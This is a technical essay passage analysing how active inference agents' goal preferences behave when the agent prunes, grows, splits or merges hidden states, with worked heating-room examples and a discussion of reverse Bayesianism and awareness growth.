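1. The designer writes h with one entry for each hidden state: 1 for "warm" and 0 for the rest. This is a one-hot vector.
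2. The agent reduces its transition probabilities to a table of yes and no. A move counts as possible if some action produces it with a probability above a small threshold, ε.
3. The agent works backwards from "warm". It can get there within one step from mild or warm, within two from cold, mild or warm, and within three from freezing as well. "Fuse blown" never joins the list.
4. The agent looks up its current state. If the room is freezing, the goal is three steps away, so the next state must be one from which it is at most two steps away. Cold, mild and warm are eligible, while freezing and "fuse blown" are not.
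5. Each action receives a penalty, H, for its chance of leading to an ineligible state.
6. The agent applies the softmax function to −G − H instead of −G.

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) defines the penalty as H = −Σₛ Q(s|a) · ln P(s), where P is a prior that encodes the intended future. If an ineligible state has a prior of 0.001 and an eligible one carries no penalty, waiting and the boost switch each incur a penalty of 6.9. Heating works 80% of the time, so its penalty is 1.4. Before G is included, heating is therefore about 250 times as likely as waiting. The agent has predicted only one step ahead, and the rest of the planning comes from the backward search.

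Friston and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the agent rearranges four balls on three towers to match a target. They set 100 problems and allowed up to 12 moves for each. An agent with preferences only over what it saw solved the problems that needed four moves or fewer. An agent with the target arrangement as its intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more. Preferences over what the agent sees reward arrangements that look like the target, even when they are many moves away from it.

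But the Hanoi agent had already learned its 360 states and the moves between them, and in a maze experiment the agent received its target only after exploring the maze. Friston and colleagues say that inductive planning suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of transitions. They add that a baby could not act intentionally, in their sense, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. An agent halfway through rebuilding its states lacks a precise model in much the same way.

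This form is also the most vulnerable to revision because h puts all its weight on one entry. An agent with a graded preference for warm, then mild, then cold would still prefer mild to cold after losing "warm". But if a revision deletes "warm" from the one-hot h, only zeros remain. No state is ever eligible, so every action gets the same penalty, and equal penalties cancel in the softmax. By these equations, the agent would go back to acting on G alone, as it would without an intention.

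Marking more than one state causes a different problem. When h contains several intended states, the MATLAB implementation that Friston and colleagues describe selects the one the agent can reach in the fewest steps. Suppose "warm" splits into "warm room" and "cold room with a hot thermometer", and both inherit the mark. If heating the thermometer with a match takes fewer steps than warming the room with the heater, the agent will use the match.

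Inductive planning also depends on every state along the route, not only the last one. Suppose the agent adds a sixth state and, having no experience of it, gives each of its transitions a probability of 1/6. If ε is below 1/6, the new state counts as one step from "warm", so a state the agent has barely seen looks like a shortcut. Experience should eventually correct this mistake.

Relearning the likelihood can also close a route, because the implementation rules out moves to states with outcomes the agent strongly dislikes. In the maze, the agent disliked black squares. When the dislike was mild, it took a shortcut across one and then ran into a barrier. When the dislike was strong, it planned a detour of about 20 steps. It could avoid black squares only after learning where they were.

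A commentator on LessWrong, writing alongside the abstract of *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, notes that the paper recommends this kind of goal for its speed, which is a capability and not a safety property. The commentator thinks planning over states is probably better for safety, but calls the papers arguing for it incomplete at best. A complete argument would have to address what happens to h when the states change.

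One way to protect h is to derive it from outcomes. In *From pixels to planning* (2024), the agent first learns the structure of its model, and the designers then specify the events that entail a reward as goals. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) starts from a preferred observation and extends the preference back through the world model to the belief states that lead towards it. An agent could repeat either procedure after each revision to get new intended states. But "an event that entails a reward" is a goal over percepts, so de Blanc's objection applies again.

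### Which outcome preferences a likelihood allows

*Reframing the expected free energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a goal written over outcomes often has no corresponding state preference. A designer therefore can't rely on avoiding the trade-off by writing the goal over outcomes and working out the matching state preference after every revision.

They were not studying changes of ontology. The literature contains four common formulations of expected free energy, some of which refer to preferred outcomes and others to preferred states, and they wanted to derive all four from one definition. The derivation needs a joint target distribution over states and outcomes, and it requires the likelihood in that target to be the agent's own A. The rules of probability then force

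Cₒ = A · Cₛ

where Cₒ is the preference over outcomes and Cₛ the preference over states. The entries of Cₛ are probabilities, so Cₒ has to be a weighted average of the columns of A.

In the heated room, the columns of A are (0.9, 0.1) for warm and (0.2, 0.8) for cold. A compatible preference can therefore give a high reading any probability from 0.2 to 0.9. A preference of 0.85 is attainable, with weights of 0.93 on warm and 0.07 on cold. If the agent relearns the warm column as (0.7, 0.3), the upper limit drops to 0.7, and the equation for 0.85 gives weights of 1.3 and −0.3, which are not probabilities. Champion and colleagues give a similar example with weights of 2 and −1, and note that rescaling cannot fix it because the solution is unique.

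One new observation can make a preference incompatible with the model. If the 0.9 comes from nine high readings out of ten, one more low reading in a warm room lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82, and a preference of 0.85 is then out of range. A sharper preference of 0.99 was incompatible from the start.

Changing the number of states also changes the limits. When the agent splits "warm" into "heated" at 0.95 and "sunlit" at 0.85, the range widens to 0.95, so a preference of 0.85 is attainable again. But this outcome preference no longer determines which states the agent wants. The agent could always want a sunlit room, or want a heated room 87% of the time and a cold one 13%, or want any mixture of the two.

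Champion and colleagues note that the result restricts outcome preferences only when the theory also requires preferences over states. They stress that agents with just one kind of preference work perfectly well; only the link between the formulations fails. For example, an agent that wants 85% high readings when a warm room gives only 70% can never reduce its risk below 0.07, but it still prefers warm to cold.

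The table of actions above contains a small instance of this failure. Wanting a warm room with probability 0.8 implies wanting a high reading with probability 0.76, but the example used 0.8 for both, so the two preferences are incompatible. As a result, the state version of G for heating (0.360) is lower than the outcome version (0.365), which can never happen when the preferences are compatible.

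The constraint disappears if every state produces its own distinctive reading with certainty, but then each reading reveals the state. The constraint may matter for models like the one in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, which has preferences of both kinds. An agent that treats the two priors as rewards can add them even if the priors are inconsistent. If its predictions have to match both distributions exactly, no plan can succeed unless the two satisfy the equation.

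Champion and colleagues conclude that preferences over states are safer in this respect because all of them are valid. They also report that the state version of expected free energy can be justified by assuming that the agent reaches its preferences, while the outcome version so far has no justification. But they acknowledge that preferences over outcomes are often more practical. Preferences over states require a complete model, perhaps after a period of structure learning, and the states that deep neural networks learn may be too entangled for anyone to write preferences over them.

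Their use of "safer" refers to the algebra of one fixed model. De Blanc's problem favors the opposite choice, because a preference over states may not survive when the agent replaces those states, even though it always fits the current likelihood. A preference over outcomes survives the replacement, but the likelihood may drift until no preference over states matches the one over outcomes.

### When one level's outcomes are another level's states

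So far the outcomes have been readings from a physical sensor, which are not affected when the agent revises its model. In hierarchical active inference models, only the lowest level has outcomes of this kind. The model in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* has two levels, joined by what the paper calls a grounding likelihood, which maps states of the upper level to states of the lower one. A preferred observation at the upper level becomes a goal state at the lower level. The upper level's goal over outcomes is therefore a goal over the lower level's hidden states, so a change of model can break it.

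Suppose the heating agent has an upper level that represents how the household's day is going. Its observations are the room states "warm" and "cold", and it prefers to observe "warm" in the evening. When the lower level splits "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit", the upper level has three possible observations instead of two, and its preference has no entry for the new ones. De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's sensor symbols never change. That assumption no longer holds for the upper level, even though the thermometer is unchanged.

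*From pixels to planning* writes goals as events at the top level of the model, and each event summarises patterns in the levels beneath it. A revision at any of those lower levels could change what an event stands for while the list of events, and the goal written on it, stay the same. The more levels a model has, the more places there are for this to happen.

A hierarchical agent could attempt a repair by keeping the upper-level goal and relearning only the grounding likelihood, which would then map the old goal to the new lower-level states. Experience can supply part of this mapping by showing that "heated" and "sunlit" both occur on evenings when the upper level used to observe "warm". But experience can't show whether the person who wrote the goal would have minded a room that is warm only until sunset.

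## Formal analysis: what pruning and growing a model do to a goal

In the examples so far, the model had changed before the calculation began. An active inference agent decides when to change its model by comparing how well different models predict its observations. It prunes the model with Bayesian model reduction and grows it with model expansion. Neither procedure was designed to preserve goals, and a goal written as a prior can look like a part of the model that predicts badly.

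### Scoring a simpler prior

The evidence for a model is P(o), the probability the model gave to the observations before they arrived. Calculating P(o) from scratch for every candidate model would mean redoing all of the agent's inference. Bayesian model reduction avoids this by reusing results the agent already has. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

Let ν be something the agent learns, such as the entries of A. The agent has a full prior, P(ν), and wants to know whether a simpler, reduced prior, P̃(ν), would have done better. Only the prior differs, so both models share the likelihood P(o|ν), and Bayes' rule gives

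```
P(ν) · P(o|ν) = P(ν|o) · P(o)
P̃(ν) · P(o|ν) = P̃(ν|o) · P̃(o)
```

Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood. Multiplying both sides by P(ν|o) then gives

```
P(ν|o) · P̃(ν)/P(ν) = P̃(ν|o) · P̃(o)/P(o)
```

Now sum both sides over every value of ν (or integrate, if ν is continuous). The reduced posterior P̃(ν|o) sums to 1, which leaves

```
P̃(o)/P(o) = E[ P̃(ν)/P(ν) ]
ln P̃(o) − ln P(o) = ln E[ P̃(ν)/P(ν) ]
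```

where E is the average under the full posterior, P(ν|o). The reduced prior wins if, on average, it gives more probability than the full prior to the values the agent now believes in. In practice the agent uses its approximate posterior for the average.

When the priors are Dirichlet counts, the average has an exact form, which *Active inference and artificial reasoning* also uses. Write a for the counts in the full prior, a′ for those in the reduced prior and n for the observed counts:

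ln P̃(o) − ln P(o) = ln B(a′ + n) − ln B(a′) − ln B(a + n) + ln B(a)

B is the beta function. For two whole-number counts, B(x, y) = (x − 1)! (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)!.

The units are nats, the natural-log equivalent of bits. In principle any result above zero favours the reduced prior, but *Active inference and artificial reasoning* sets a threshold of 16 nats, or odds of about nine million to one, before the agent commits to one model over its rivals. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues also advise caution, because choosing a prior after seeing the data is a form of maximum likelihood, and an agent that does it too early will overfit.

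Pruning can remove many parameters without harming prediction. In *Supervised structure learning*, pruning removed 65,448 of the 2,336,768 likelihood parameters in a model of handwritten digits, and the model's accuracy went from 96.12% to 96.14%.

### Adding a state

The log evidence for a model equals its accuracy minus its complexity. Accuracy measures how well the agent's updated beliefs fit the data, and complexity measures how far those beliefs moved from the prior. An agent should add a state only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the increase in complexity. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues note that extra states can even reduce complexity, because many estimates that stay near their priors may add up to less complexity than a few that move far from theirs.

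Suppose the heating agent has a record of twenty occasions when the room was warm. On ten of them the heater had warmed it, and the room was still warm at the next step nine times. On the other ten the sun had warmed it, and it stayed warm only twice. With flat priors, a model with a single warm state gives this record a probability of B(12, 10), or 1 in 3,527,160. A model with separate "heated" and "sunlit" states gives it B(10, 2) × B(3, 9), or 1 in 54,450. The split wins by 4.2 nats. If the sunlit room had stayed warm eight times out of ten, the single state would have won by 0.8 nats, because the second state would have added complexity and explained almost nothing. (The calculation assumes that the agent can already tell the two kinds of occasion apart.)

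This calculation does not include C. The agent splits "warm" because the split improves its predictions, even if its whole goal depends on that state.

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues also describe agents that start with spare hidden states, whose columns in A are uninformative at first. When an agent that has seen only birds meets a cat, one of the spare columns comes to represent cats, without anyone telling the agent that a new category exists.

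### Preferences that influence the model

A newer rule makes the choice of model depend partly on the goal. *Supervised structure learning* treats the selection of a model as if it were an action and uses expected free energy as a prior over models. The log odds of an expanded model m′ against the present model m become

log odds = [ln P(o|m′) − ln P(o|m)] + [G(m) − G(m′)]

G(m) = −(mutual information between states and outcomes) − E[ln C(o)]

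(One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign for G. The version here follows its description in words, that an expanded model should improve the expected free energy.)

Mutual information measures how much a reading reveals about the state. If warm and cold rooms are equally common, splitting "warm" into "heated", which gives high readings 95% of the time, and "sunlit", which gives them 85% of the time, raises mutual information from 0.275 to 0.283 nats. This increase is only a very weak reason to make the split.

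The other term favors models that predict preferred outcomes. A footnote in the paper presents this as a reason to find such models more plausible in advance. With C at 0.8 for a high reading and 0.2 for a low one, a model that predicts high readings ten percentage points more often gains 0.14 nats from that difference alone. The effect should usually be small when the agent is deciding whether to add a state, because both models use counts of the same readings and so predict them about equally often. The digit experiment had no such effect because no digit was preferred to any other.

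Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, apply the same score to a different choice: whether to count a new observation at all. Here the preference term doesn't cancel. Suppose the heating agent has counted nine high readings and one low one in warm rooms, and two high and eight low in cold rooms. These are the effects of counting one more reading:

| New reading | Mutual information | Expected cost | G |
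|---|---|---|---|
| High, in a warm room | +0.010 | −0.030 | −0.039 |
| Low, in a warm room | −0.070 | +0.036 | +0.106 |
| High, in a cold room | −0.054 | −0.030 | +0.025 |
| Low, in a cold room | +0.013 | +0.036 | +0.023 |

The heating agent counts a reading with a probability that depends on the change in G multiplied by a sensitivity parameter. If the parameter is large, it counts only high readings in warm rooms. It ignores low readings in cold rooms because they go against its preferences, although an agent with no preferences would count them too, because they are informative.

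This matters for a goal over readings, because hidden states get their value through A. If the agent counts only high readings in warm rooms, its estimate of how often the thermometer reads high in a warm room can only rise, even if the thermometer is failing.

The procedure in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* also uses goals to decide which states to keep. After random play supplies the model's structure, the agent learns parameters only from stretches of play that include a reward. It then keeps the states from which it can reach a goal. This protects goal states from pruning, but it could remove states a designer would want the agent to know about. In the room with a boost switch, no route leads from "fuse blown" to "warm", so this rule would remove "fuse blown".

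### A preference that the data contradict

Evidence measures how well a prior predicts data. A preference is supposed to describe what the agent will bring about, so it may predict the data very badly until the agent succeeds.

Suppose the heating agent stores its preference as Dirichlet counts of 9 for a high reading and 1 for a low one, so it aims for 90% of readings to be high. The heater then fails and the room stays cold. In a cold room, 20% of readings are high, so ten readings would typically include two high and eight low. The agent considers replacing its preference with the flat counts (1, 1), which favour neither reading.

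| Prior counts | Probability of the ten readings | Counts after learning | Preference for a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | B(11, 9) / B(9, 1) = 1 in 92,378 | (11, 9) | 0.55 |
| (1, 1) | B(3, 9) / B(1, 1) = 1 in 495 | (3, 9) | 0.25 |

The flat prior makes the readings about 187 times as probable, so model comparison favors it by 5.2 nats (ln 187). If the agent adopts the flat prior and keeps what it has learned since, it will prefer low readings to high ones by three to one. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* instead replaces the agent's learned counts with those of the selected model, which would leave this agent indifferent. In either case, the agent has no reason to warm the room once somebody repairs the heater. Even without pruning, learning reduces the preference from 0.90 to 0.55.

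If the heater had worked and produced eight high readings and two low ones, the comparison would have favored the original preference by 0.4 nats. Reduction therefore tends to keep goals the agent has achieved and discard those it has not yet achieved.

It can also penalize strong preferences more than weak ones. With counts of (99, 1), the preference falls 20.5 nats below the flat prior after the same ten readings, well past the 16-nat threshold. The (9, 1) preference would never reach that threshold if high readings stayed at 20%, because its deficit levels off at about 10.7 nats.

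This failure follows from a calculation, and no one has reported it happening. It would require an agent that treats C as a prior open to revision, and many agents don't. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, for example, reduction applies only to the part of the likelihood that links hidden states to feedback. The agent has no informative preferences while it works out the rules of its task, and acquires them once it has selected a model. But the theory does not rule out revising C. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues say that preferences depend on data and that an agent can therefore learn them over time.

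### Preferences that experience cannot change

The standard safeguard against this is to give an agent's innate preferences infinite precision, as Da Costa, Parr and colleagues do. This precision comes from a hyperprior, a prior over the parameters of another prior. If the hyperprior puts all its weight on one set of values, every alternative has a probability of zero and no amount of evidence can raise it, so the flat prior's advantage of 5.2 nats would have no effect.

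Very large counts, such as (9000, 1000), approximate infinite precision and stop gradual learning. After the ten readings from the cold room, the preference for a high reading is still 0.899. But if C remains open to model reduction, this preference loses to the flat prior by 12.4 nats, more than the (9, 1) version did, and by about 26 nats after twenty readings in the same proportion. Large counts make the preference a more confident prediction, so it scores worse when it is wrong. To protect the preference, the programmer has to exclude C from the comparison.

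With C excluded, the safeguard works for the numbers. I don't think it works for the goal, if the goal is over hidden states.

A state's meaning depends on its column in A and its entries in B, which the agent keeps revising. The hyperprior fixes how much the agent wants a state but not what the state means, so "sunny" could still end up with the 0.8 meant for "warm". Da Costa, Parr and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which follows from combining their safeguard with their account of structure learning.

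Their own example, a preference for a body temperature around 37°C, may be a preference over a hidden state. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat the temperature of a heat source as a hidden state and the sensation of warmth as the outcome, and body temperature may be hidden in the same way. Such a preference may be safe in an animal whose nerves keep the state tied to the same part of the body for life, but an artificial agent that builds its own states has no guarantee that a state will stay tied to the same thing.

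A preference over hidden states needs a probability for each spare state, and the designer has to choose it before the state stands for anything. Suppose the designer enters 0.001, and the agent later uses the state to represent a room with the lamp on. Any action certain to lead there has a risk of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, so the agent will strongly avoid that state. Experience might eventually correct an ordinary prior, but infinite precision makes the mistake permanent.

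Da Costa, Parr and colleagues also say that writing risk over outcomes is most useful when the model is unknown or its states are changing during structure learning. Combined with the hyperprior, this fixes both the numbers and the things they apply to, provided the sensors stay the same.

But moving from states to outcomes can change the goal. The exact relation is

risk over states = risk over outcomes + expected divergence between posteriors

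where the last term compares the beliefs about states that the agent would form after each outcome with those implied by its preference. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues assume that this term is close to zero. In the heated room it isn't. For an agent that wants a warm room with probability 0.8, waiting in the cold has a risk over states of 1.61. The matching preference over readings gives a high reading 0.76, and the risk of waiting falls to 0.70. The thermometer is too unreliable for readings to stand in for states, so more than half of the penalty for leaving the room cold disappears. The outcome version also brings back the incentive to hold a match to the thermometer.

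### Merging a wanted state with an unwanted one

A goal can also disappear when no evidence counts against it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe agents that merge a newly learned concept with similar ones when this gives a simpler model with higher model evidence. Their account does not cover what happens if the agent wants one of the merged states and not the other.

Suppose the heater can run on solar or grid power, and the designer wants the room warm but strongly prefers solar. The agent has three hidden states, "warm by solar", "warm by grid" and "cold", and C gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The agent has no electricity meter. In ten readings from each kind of warm room, the thermometer read high nine times with solar power and eight times with grid power.

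The same arithmetic applies to the heated and sunlit rooms that behaved alike. The readings have a probability of 1 in 23,940 under a single warm state and 1 in 54,450 under two states, so merging is favored by 0.8 nats. If the two kinds of room produce the same readings, more data will usually strengthen the case for merging.

Suppose each way of heating works 80% of the time and the agent has to pick one. Before the merger, solar has a risk of 0.11 and grid power 1.66, so with equal ambiguity the agent chooses solar 83% of the time. After the merger, both actions lead to the same warm state with the same probability, so they have the same G and the agent chooses each half the time. No rule for setting the merged state's entry in C can restore the preference for solar, because any entry applies equally to both actions.

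As a predictor, the agent has made no mistake. It had two explanations for the same readings and kept the simpler one. If someone later installed an electricity meter, the agent would probably learn the distinction again. But unless it had kept the old entries of C and a record of what they referred to, it would not know which kind of power the designer wanted.

A reused state could do more harm than a lost one. In the scheme that Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe, the agent can reset the likelihood columns that a merger frees and use them for new concepts. Suppose the merged warm state keeps the column for "warm by grid", which frees the column for "warm by solar". If the agent next encounters an open window, which is new to it, the freed column may come to represent that. If the column still has its entry of 0.7, protected by an infinitely precise hyperprior, the agent will start trying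 to get the window open.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose a more general way to simplify the search for models. Many models express the same information and differ only by a symmetry, such as a reordering of their states. The researchers suggest that agents search over classes of equivalent models, which would make the search much smaller.

Whether this is safe for a goal depends on whether the preference counts as part of the model's information. If it does, a model that prefers solar power should differ from one that prefers the grid, even if both predict the same readings. If C is outside the world model, the two models are equivalent, and nothing in the model or the search marks the difference between solar and grid power as worth keeping.

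## Formal analysis: rules for carrying a preference into a new set of states

An agent that splits "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit" can divide its old preference between the new states or give each the full preference. With a utility function, it is natural to give each the full preference, because both states can be worth 10 without changing the value of any other state. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can't give both states the old probability and leave the rest unchanged. This constraint considerably affects what the agent does next.

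### Sharing a preference or copying it

Take the room with four levels of warmth again, and let C be 0.05 for freezing, 0.05 for cold, 0.05 for mild and 0.85 for warm. The agent then prefers warm to any other state by odds of 17 to 1. (No paper works through this example. The calculations apply the published definition of risk to invented numbers.)

When "warm" splits into two states, one rule divides its probability of 0.85 equally between them, so each gets 0.425. The other rule gives each new state the full value of the old state it came from, so both get 0.85. The entries then add up to 1.85, and dividing all of them by 1.85 turns them back into probabilities.

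| | Freezing, cold, mild | Heated | Sunlit | Warm rooms in total | Odds of heated against cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.05 each | – | – | 0.85 | 17 (for "warm") |
| Carried forward | 0.05 each | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Carried back | 0.027 each | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.92 | 17 |

No distribution can keep both the total probability of warm rooms and the odds. Carrying the preference forward keeps the total but halves the odds, while carrying it back keeps the odds but raises the total.

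When the agent chooses between two equally ambiguous actions, one certain to lead to a heated room and the other certain to leave the room cold, the softmax gives them the same odds as C. Before the split, the agent made the wrong choice about 5.6% of the time. If it carries the preference forward, that rises to 10.5%, although it has only learned that a room can be warm in two ways.

The rules differ because a map from new states to old ones determines the new values but not the new probabilities. Each new state can take the value of the old state it maps to, as when de Blanc combines the old utility function with his map for the corridor. An old state's probability, however, has to be divided among the new states that map to it, and the map doesn't give the proportions. In active inference, C is a probability distribution whose logarithm acts as a utility, so there is a case for treating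 either rule as the natural one.

Carrying forward therefore needs another rule to set each new state's share. If the shares are equal, the result depends on the order in which the agent discovers the states. Suppose the agent splits "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit", and later splits "sunlit" into "morning sun" and "afternoon sun". "Heated" ends up with 0.425 and the other two with 0.2125 each. If the agent had found all three at once, each would have 0.283. An agent that adds states one at a time could easily end up with preferences that mostly reflect the order in which it learned them. Carrying back doesn't have this problem, because all three states copy the 0.85 from "warm" whatever the order.

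The agent can also divide the mass in proportion to how often each kind of room has occurred. If 80% of past warm rooms were heated, "heated" gets 0.68 and "sunlit" gets 0.17. The order of discovery no longer matters, provided the agent uses the same records throughout. But the agent now prefers a heated room to a sunlit one by four to one, only because it has used the heater a lot.

Merging raises the same choice in reverse. If the agent merges two halves that it created by an even split, both rules return the original 0.85. If it merges "mild" and "warm" instead, adding the probabilities gives the merged state 0.90 and odds of 18 against a cold room, so the agent wants "mild or warm" slightly more than it used to want "warm". Averaging the two values, which are log probabilities, gives 0.67 after renormalising and odds of about 4. Averaging looks more sensible if half of the rooms in the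 merged state will turn out mild.

### What each rule does to risk

So far each action has led to one state with certainty. Risk is a divergence between two whole distributions, which adds a complication that a utility function would not have.

Suppose the agent can warm the room by using the heater, opening the blinds, or letting a controller pick one of the two at random. All three methods are certain to work.

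| Action | Risk before the split | Carried forward | Carried back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.163 | 0.856 | 0.778 |
| Blinds | 0.163 | 0.856 | 0.778 |
| Random controller | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.085 |
| Leave the room cold | 2.996 | 2.996 | 3.611 |

Before the split, the agent had no reason to prefer one way of warming the room over another. Afterwards, the random controller beats the heater by ln 2 (about 0.693) under both rules. If all three ways have equal ambiguity, the agent's probability of choosing the controller rises from one third to one half. The agent now favours an unpredictable source of heat, which nobody wanted, because C puts weight on both halves of the split state, and an action that reliably produces one half matches C less well than a gamble between them.

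Standard algebra for the divergence shows where the extra terms come from. For one split state,

```
carried forward:  new risk = old risk + Q(warm) · D(expected mix ‖ mix in C)
carried back:     new risk = old risk − Q(warm) · H(expected mix) + ln 1.85
```

where the mix is the division of warm rooms into heated and sunlit, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. The constant ln 1.85 is the same for every action and cancels when the agent compares them.

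If every action produces the same mix of heated and sunlit rooms as C does, carrying forward leaves every risk unchanged, so this rule would suit a distinction that the agent can see but can't control. If every action leads to one definite kind of room, the entropy is zero and carrying back leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so that rule would suit a distinction that the agent fully controls. Most real distinctions fall between these cases, where both rules change the ranking.

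Finer splits make the disturbance worse. If the agent distinguishes 17 kinds of warm room and divides the preference for a warm room evenly among them, each kind gets a probability of 0.05, the same as a cold room. An action that is certain to produce one particular kind of warm room then has the same risk as leaving the room cold.

Carrying back goes wrong when the unwanted state splits. If the agent instead distinguishes 17 kinds of cold room, and each copies the old value of 0.05, the entries add up to 1.8 and the share for "warm" falls from 0.85 to 0.47. An action that makes the room warm for certain then has a risk of 0.75, and so does one that leaves the room cold with all 17 kinds equally likely. The agent is now indifferent between these two actions, even though it still prefers a warm room to any particular cold one by 17 to 1.

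A designer could remove this pressure by scoring actions only on the expected value of ln C. Carrying back would then preserve the ranking of actions, however many states split. But this would replace the divergence with an ordinary expected utility, which would remove part of what distinguishes active inference from competing theories.

### States with no ancestor

Both rules assume that each new state descends from an old one. A structure-learning agent may also add a state for something that its old model did not cover at all, such as the lamp being on. Call this state "lit". The designer has to pick a number for it, and can make room by shrinking the old entries in proportion:

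| Preference given to "lit" | Risk of an action certain to lead there | Compared with a cold room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinitely worse |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | a cold room is preferred 50 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | about the same |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | "lit" is preferred 5 to 1 |

An agent with either of the first two entries will avoid "lit", but an entry of 0.001 penalizes a small chance of ending up there by accident far less than zero does. With 0.001, a 1% chance that heating the room leads to "lit" raises the risk of heating only from 0.164 to 0.175. Curiosity won't overcome the aversion in a single step, because one reading from a two-valued thermometer provides at most 0.69 nats of information, and the gap between "lit" and a cold room is about 3.9 nats.

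The 0.2 makes the agent seek novelty, because the agent then prefers a state it knows nothing about to a mild room, even though giving the fifth state a fifth of the probability mass seems fair. Whether the agent shuns new things, ignores them or seeks them out therefore depends on the default the programmer types in, and the original preference gives no basis for choosing that default.

### Reverse Bayesianism

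Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem about beliefs, which they call awareness growth. Bayes' rule doesn't tell people what to do when they think of something that was missing from their list of possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but could not have included an unknown continent.

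In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences make four states. If the decision maker discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. If the decision maker instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits into two.

Karni and Vierø propose keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five new ones receive a total of 0.5. The old probabilities then fall to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. When old states split into pairs, the total probabilities of the pairs keep the same ratios. The rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism because ordinary updating, which also keeps ratios, moves probability in the other direction, from possibilities that the evidence has excluded to those that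 remain.

They derive the rule from axioms about choice. Under the main axiom for new consequences, if two acts differ only on the old states, discovering new states should not change which one the decision maker prefers. Another axiom, which they call invariant risk preferences, requires the decision maker to keep ranking lotteries over the old consequences the same way.

The theorems don't determine how much probability the new states receive, or how each pair divides its share. Karni and Vierø argue that this isn't a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where a prior comes from either. That is a fair reply for beliefs, since experience can correct a poor starting guess, but it is much weaker for C, because the agent never observes anything that shows 0.2 to be the wrong preference for a lit room.

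A series of discoveries shows how large the gap is. Suppose the agent adds ten unrelated states, one after another, giving each a probability of 0.2 when it is added and keeping all the earlier ratios exactly, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The four original states end up with about 11% of the probability between them. A warm room is still 17 times as attractive as a cold one, but the agent prefers its latest discovery to a warm room by more than two to one.

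Karni and Vierø (2016) address part of this gap by modelling people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. They derive from these people's choices both a belief about how likely such discoveries are and a utility for the unknown consequences. C's default entry for a new state plays much the same role as that utility. However, somebody has to decide on an artificial agent's attitude to the unknown before it has made any choices that could reveal one.

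### Beliefs go forward and values go back

The theorems of Karni and Vierø treat beliefs and utilities differently. When a state splits, its successors together inherit its probability, which is carrying forward. The utility of each old consequence stays the same, which is the aim of carrying back. The two rules don't conflict because the decision maker has separate functions for belief and utility. An active inference agent has only C, which is written like a belief but used like a utility, so the rules can conflict.

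When the agent adds a wholly new state, the two readings agree. Shrinking all the old probabilities in proportion preserves their ratios, as the rule for beliefs requires, and therefore the differences between their logarithms, as the rule for utilities requires. It also preserves the ranking of actions that reach only old states, even when the agent measures risk as a divergence, because the risk of each such action rises by the same amount. The rule for beliefs seems to suit preferences well in this case, apart from the question of how much probability the new state should get.

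The readings differ on splits, where one old consequence turns out to be two. This happens, for example, when an agent that values "warm" learns to tell heated rooms from sunlit ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* doesn't settle which reading to follow, because it models the discovery of new acts, new consequences and new links between them, but not splits.

The axiom about risk preferences also does not determine the numbers in C. If one agent's odds for a warm room are 17 to 1 and another's are 2 to 1, both rank every lottery over the four original states the same way, by the chance of a warm room. But the second agent will more readily give up warmth for information. Economists can ignore this difference because an ordinary utility function has no natural scale, whereas ln C is measured on the same scale as information.

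Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which the probabilities a person assigns depend on how finely the possibilities are described. In that model, when a description breaks an event into parts, the probabilities of the parts may add up to more than the probability assigned to the undivided event. The rise from 0.85 to 0.92 under carrying back is an effect of the same kind. Most people would call it a framing effect in a belief, but in a preference it is a drawback that comes with keeping the odds.

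### Objections to keeping the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish refinement, which splits old possibilities, from expansion, which adds possibilities the old list left out, and offer counterexamples to the rule in both cases.

In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to their being just warm friends. The new possibility therefore changes the ratio between the probabilities of two existing ones, as well as adding to your list.

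In the example of refinement, a cinema shows one foreign film a night, either a thriller or a comedy. You then realize that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You are now more confident that tonight's film is a thriller, though you have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

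Defenders of the rule could say that such cases involve two steps, first a growth in awareness that leaves the ratios unchanged and then an ordinary change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing would prompt the second step. They also deny that you were merely correcting sloppy reasoning about the cinema, since you could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty.

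They also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity, under which your probabilities conditional on the possibilities you used to think were exhaustive should stay the same. In a refinement, those possibilities still cover everything, so the principle requires all the old probabilities to stay the same, and the cinema example refutes it. They leave open whether it holds for expansions. They conclude that keeping the ratios makes sense when the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the possibilities being compared.

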